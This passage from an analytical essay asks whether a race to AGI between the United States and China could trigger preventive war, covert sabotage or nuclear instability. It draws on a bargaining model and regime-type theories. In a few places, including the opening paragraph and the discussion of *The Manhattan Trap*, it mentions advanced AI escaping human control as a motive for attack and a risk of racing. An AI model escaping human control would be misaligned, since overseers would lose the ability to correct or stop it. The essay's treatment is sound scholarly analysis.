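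A president might instead justify an attack by the danger that a rival will lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues emphasise that an advanced AI could escape human control, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also intend their threat of sabotage to deter reckless projects. An attack for this reason would not strictly be preventive war, because the attacker would fear the AI more than the rival's power. But it might be easier to defend in public, since the government could say it was protecting everyone, including the Chinese. A government with the ordinary preventive motive would therefore have good reason to use the same argument.

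As in the Iran war, the president would not necessarily need the public's agreement beforehand, and Senator Hawley's objection to ground troops would not apply to missiles or cyberattacks. Saunders's account of advisers is most useful here because, if Congress can't stop an attack and voters learn of it too late, predicting what the United States would do depends on knowing who holds four or five senior posts at the time.

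### If the leader attacks to stay ahead

The inequality suggests one explanation for RAND's finding that a war to preserve a monopoly is the more likely kind. A state that already has AGI risks little of today's prize by fighting. Suppose A has AGI and B does not, and A's chance of winning a war is 0.9 today but will drop to 0.5 once B also has AGI. The fall is 0.4, the same as before, so with F = 6 A still loses 2.4 by waiting. The terms on the other side add up to only 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1, so even a leader who feels the full cost of the war attacks unless k is above 0.3.

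The attacker might well be a democracy. Mazarr notes that American officials and AI company leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. If they are right, the American government would be the most tempted to defend a monopoly. The kind of war that RAND considers more likely would then be the kind that democracies avoid, according to Schweller's theory.

Schweller's rule offers less protection here than it seems to, because it allows democracies to attack weak opponents. An AI that gave the United States a 90 per cent chance of winning with few losses would make China a weak opponent. Lee's theory also offers less protection, because AI that made a fast surprise attack possible would remove the fear of a long war.

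The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the obvious precedent, but it shows little about what a president would do with a usable monopoly that was about to end, because the United States had few bombs and Truman expected its lead to last. Most Americans rejected preventive war when Gallup asked in 1954. Voters in a leading country feel safe, and it is hard to convince them that they must fight now because they will feel less safe later. k is probably highest in this situation.

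The incentive to attack also depends on how long the lead would last. If it were permanent, the leader could keep its advantage without fighting, and only the country behind would have a strong reason to attack. If China could copy American advances within months, it could simply wait, while the United States would have to use its advantage at once or lose it. But such a short lead would be hard to use because, as Stokes points out, AGI has to be put to work before it produces military power. The leader should be most tempted to defend its monopoly by force when the lead lasts just long enough to build new weapons.

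### Secret attacks, gradual progress and power at home

The choice so far has been between open war and peace. Covert sabotage is a third option, and it needs no public consent in either country. The expected political damage to the leader is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty for being discovered, as with Israel's raids, plus the effects of any retaliation by the target.

Suppose a secret operation costs A half as much as open war and works equally well. A leader who feels the full cost now acts if F is above 5, and one who feels half of it acts if F is above 4.4. Both are more willing to act than before, and accountability makes a difference over a range half as wide, because the cost they weigh differently is smaller. If sabotage is less reliable and p1 is only 0.4, neither acts at F = 6. The decision therefore depends partly on whether sabotage can stop an AI programme,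 which Rendall and colleagues think is unclear for cyberattacks.

Sabotage is also difficult to punish. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that everyone would know who had carried out a large military strike, but many other attacks could remain covert, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Both kinds of government might therefore use sabotage more freely than open force. But a leader who suspects sabotage cannot always tell it from an accident, and may retaliate when there was no attack.

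Gradual progress would also give both dictators and elected leaders less reason to attack at any given moment. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. In the earlier illustration of Powell's condition, where war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of 40 percentage points in one step is enough to cause a war, but four steps of 10 points each are not.

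Slow AI progress also makes it harder to justify war to the public. Elected leaders have usually needed an event to do so, such as an invasion or a terrorist attack, and a series of modest software improvements gives them nothing comparable. Dictators do not need to persuade voters, so this obstacle affects democracies more. The difference between regimes would shrink only because neither government would have much motive left to attack.

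Sarah Kreps thinks the slow progress that reassures Mazarr is dangerous. In the collection with Brundage and colleagues, she argues that the long uncertain period before AGI is the riskiest, because governments will be guessing at each other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, since competitors cut corners on safety. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a general reason to share Kreps's concern about guessing. States have private information about their own strength and incentives to misrepresent it, so two states may fail to find a bargain that both prefer to war. This problem is worse for AI than for missiles because nobody can count AI. The slow progress Mazarr describes removes much of the commitment problem but not the information problem.

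AI programmes could also make democracies less democratic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name three main risks of a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy. They think the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give whoever controls it decisive power over other countries, it would presumably give them the same power at home.

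A secret national programme would give a president information that few legislators had, and those few might be unable to discuss it. A president who relied on AI for planning and intelligence would also need fewer officials, including those who might object to a war. Vagts associated preventive war with small councils deciding in secret, and a democracy racing for AGI might come to make decisions about war that way. This is speculation, and employees, shareholders and competitors of American AI companies can talk to the press. These changes would matter less in China, where most of these checks are already weak.

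Predictions based on regime type should carry less weight the further ahead they extend, because checks on leaders can change. If the United States reached AGI first, its president might not face the same checks as in the period Schweller studied.

### Nuclear weapons

The strongest reason to expect peace is that each country can destroy the other's cities after being attacked. This deterrent has little to do with their form of government. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

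If the cost of war in the example rises to 5 for each side, a leader who feels the full cost faces a total of 10.5, against a loss from waiting of 2.4. A leader who feels half the cost faces 8. A leader who feels none of it still faces 5.5, because B would also suffer in a later war and would concede a good deal to avoid it. None of the three attacks, and even the leader who feels none of the cost would attack only if F exceeded 13.

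A dictator would also have trouble shielding himself from the harm of a nuclear war. He may not care about soldiers, but retaliation would threaten his capital, his army and the party or security service that keeps him in power. Dictators and elected leaders therefore probably differ less over nuclear war than over any other kind of war.

This protection lasts only as long as nuclear weapons remain usable after an attack. According to the American legal institute LawAI, the most important question about AGI is whether it breaks nuclear deterrence, for example by enabling one state to disable another's arsenal. Suppose B's AI would let it fight a later war at no cost. B would then have no reason to make concessions, and the total facing A's leader would fall to 5.5 if he feels the full cost and to 3 if he feels half. Either total is still enough to keep the peace at F = 6. But a leader who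 felt less than 38 per cent of the cost would attack, so regime type would matter again.

Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies the model, doubts that AGI will have this effect. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that it will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Nobody could test either under realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

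Fearon argues persuasively about what AI could do, but leaders act on what they think it can do, as Mueller points out in the same collection. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues also allow that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

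A state losing ground might also hand its launch decisions to a machine, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating the decision might deter a preventive attack, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous under any form of government.

Regime type probably matters most if a leader receives a mistaken report that AI has made the enemy's retaliation impossible. Eisenhower's army chief of staff could object to preventive war without immediately losing his job. A Chinese general who told Xi that a new AI system would not find every American submarine would be taking a greater risk, especially after what happened to Zhang Youxia.
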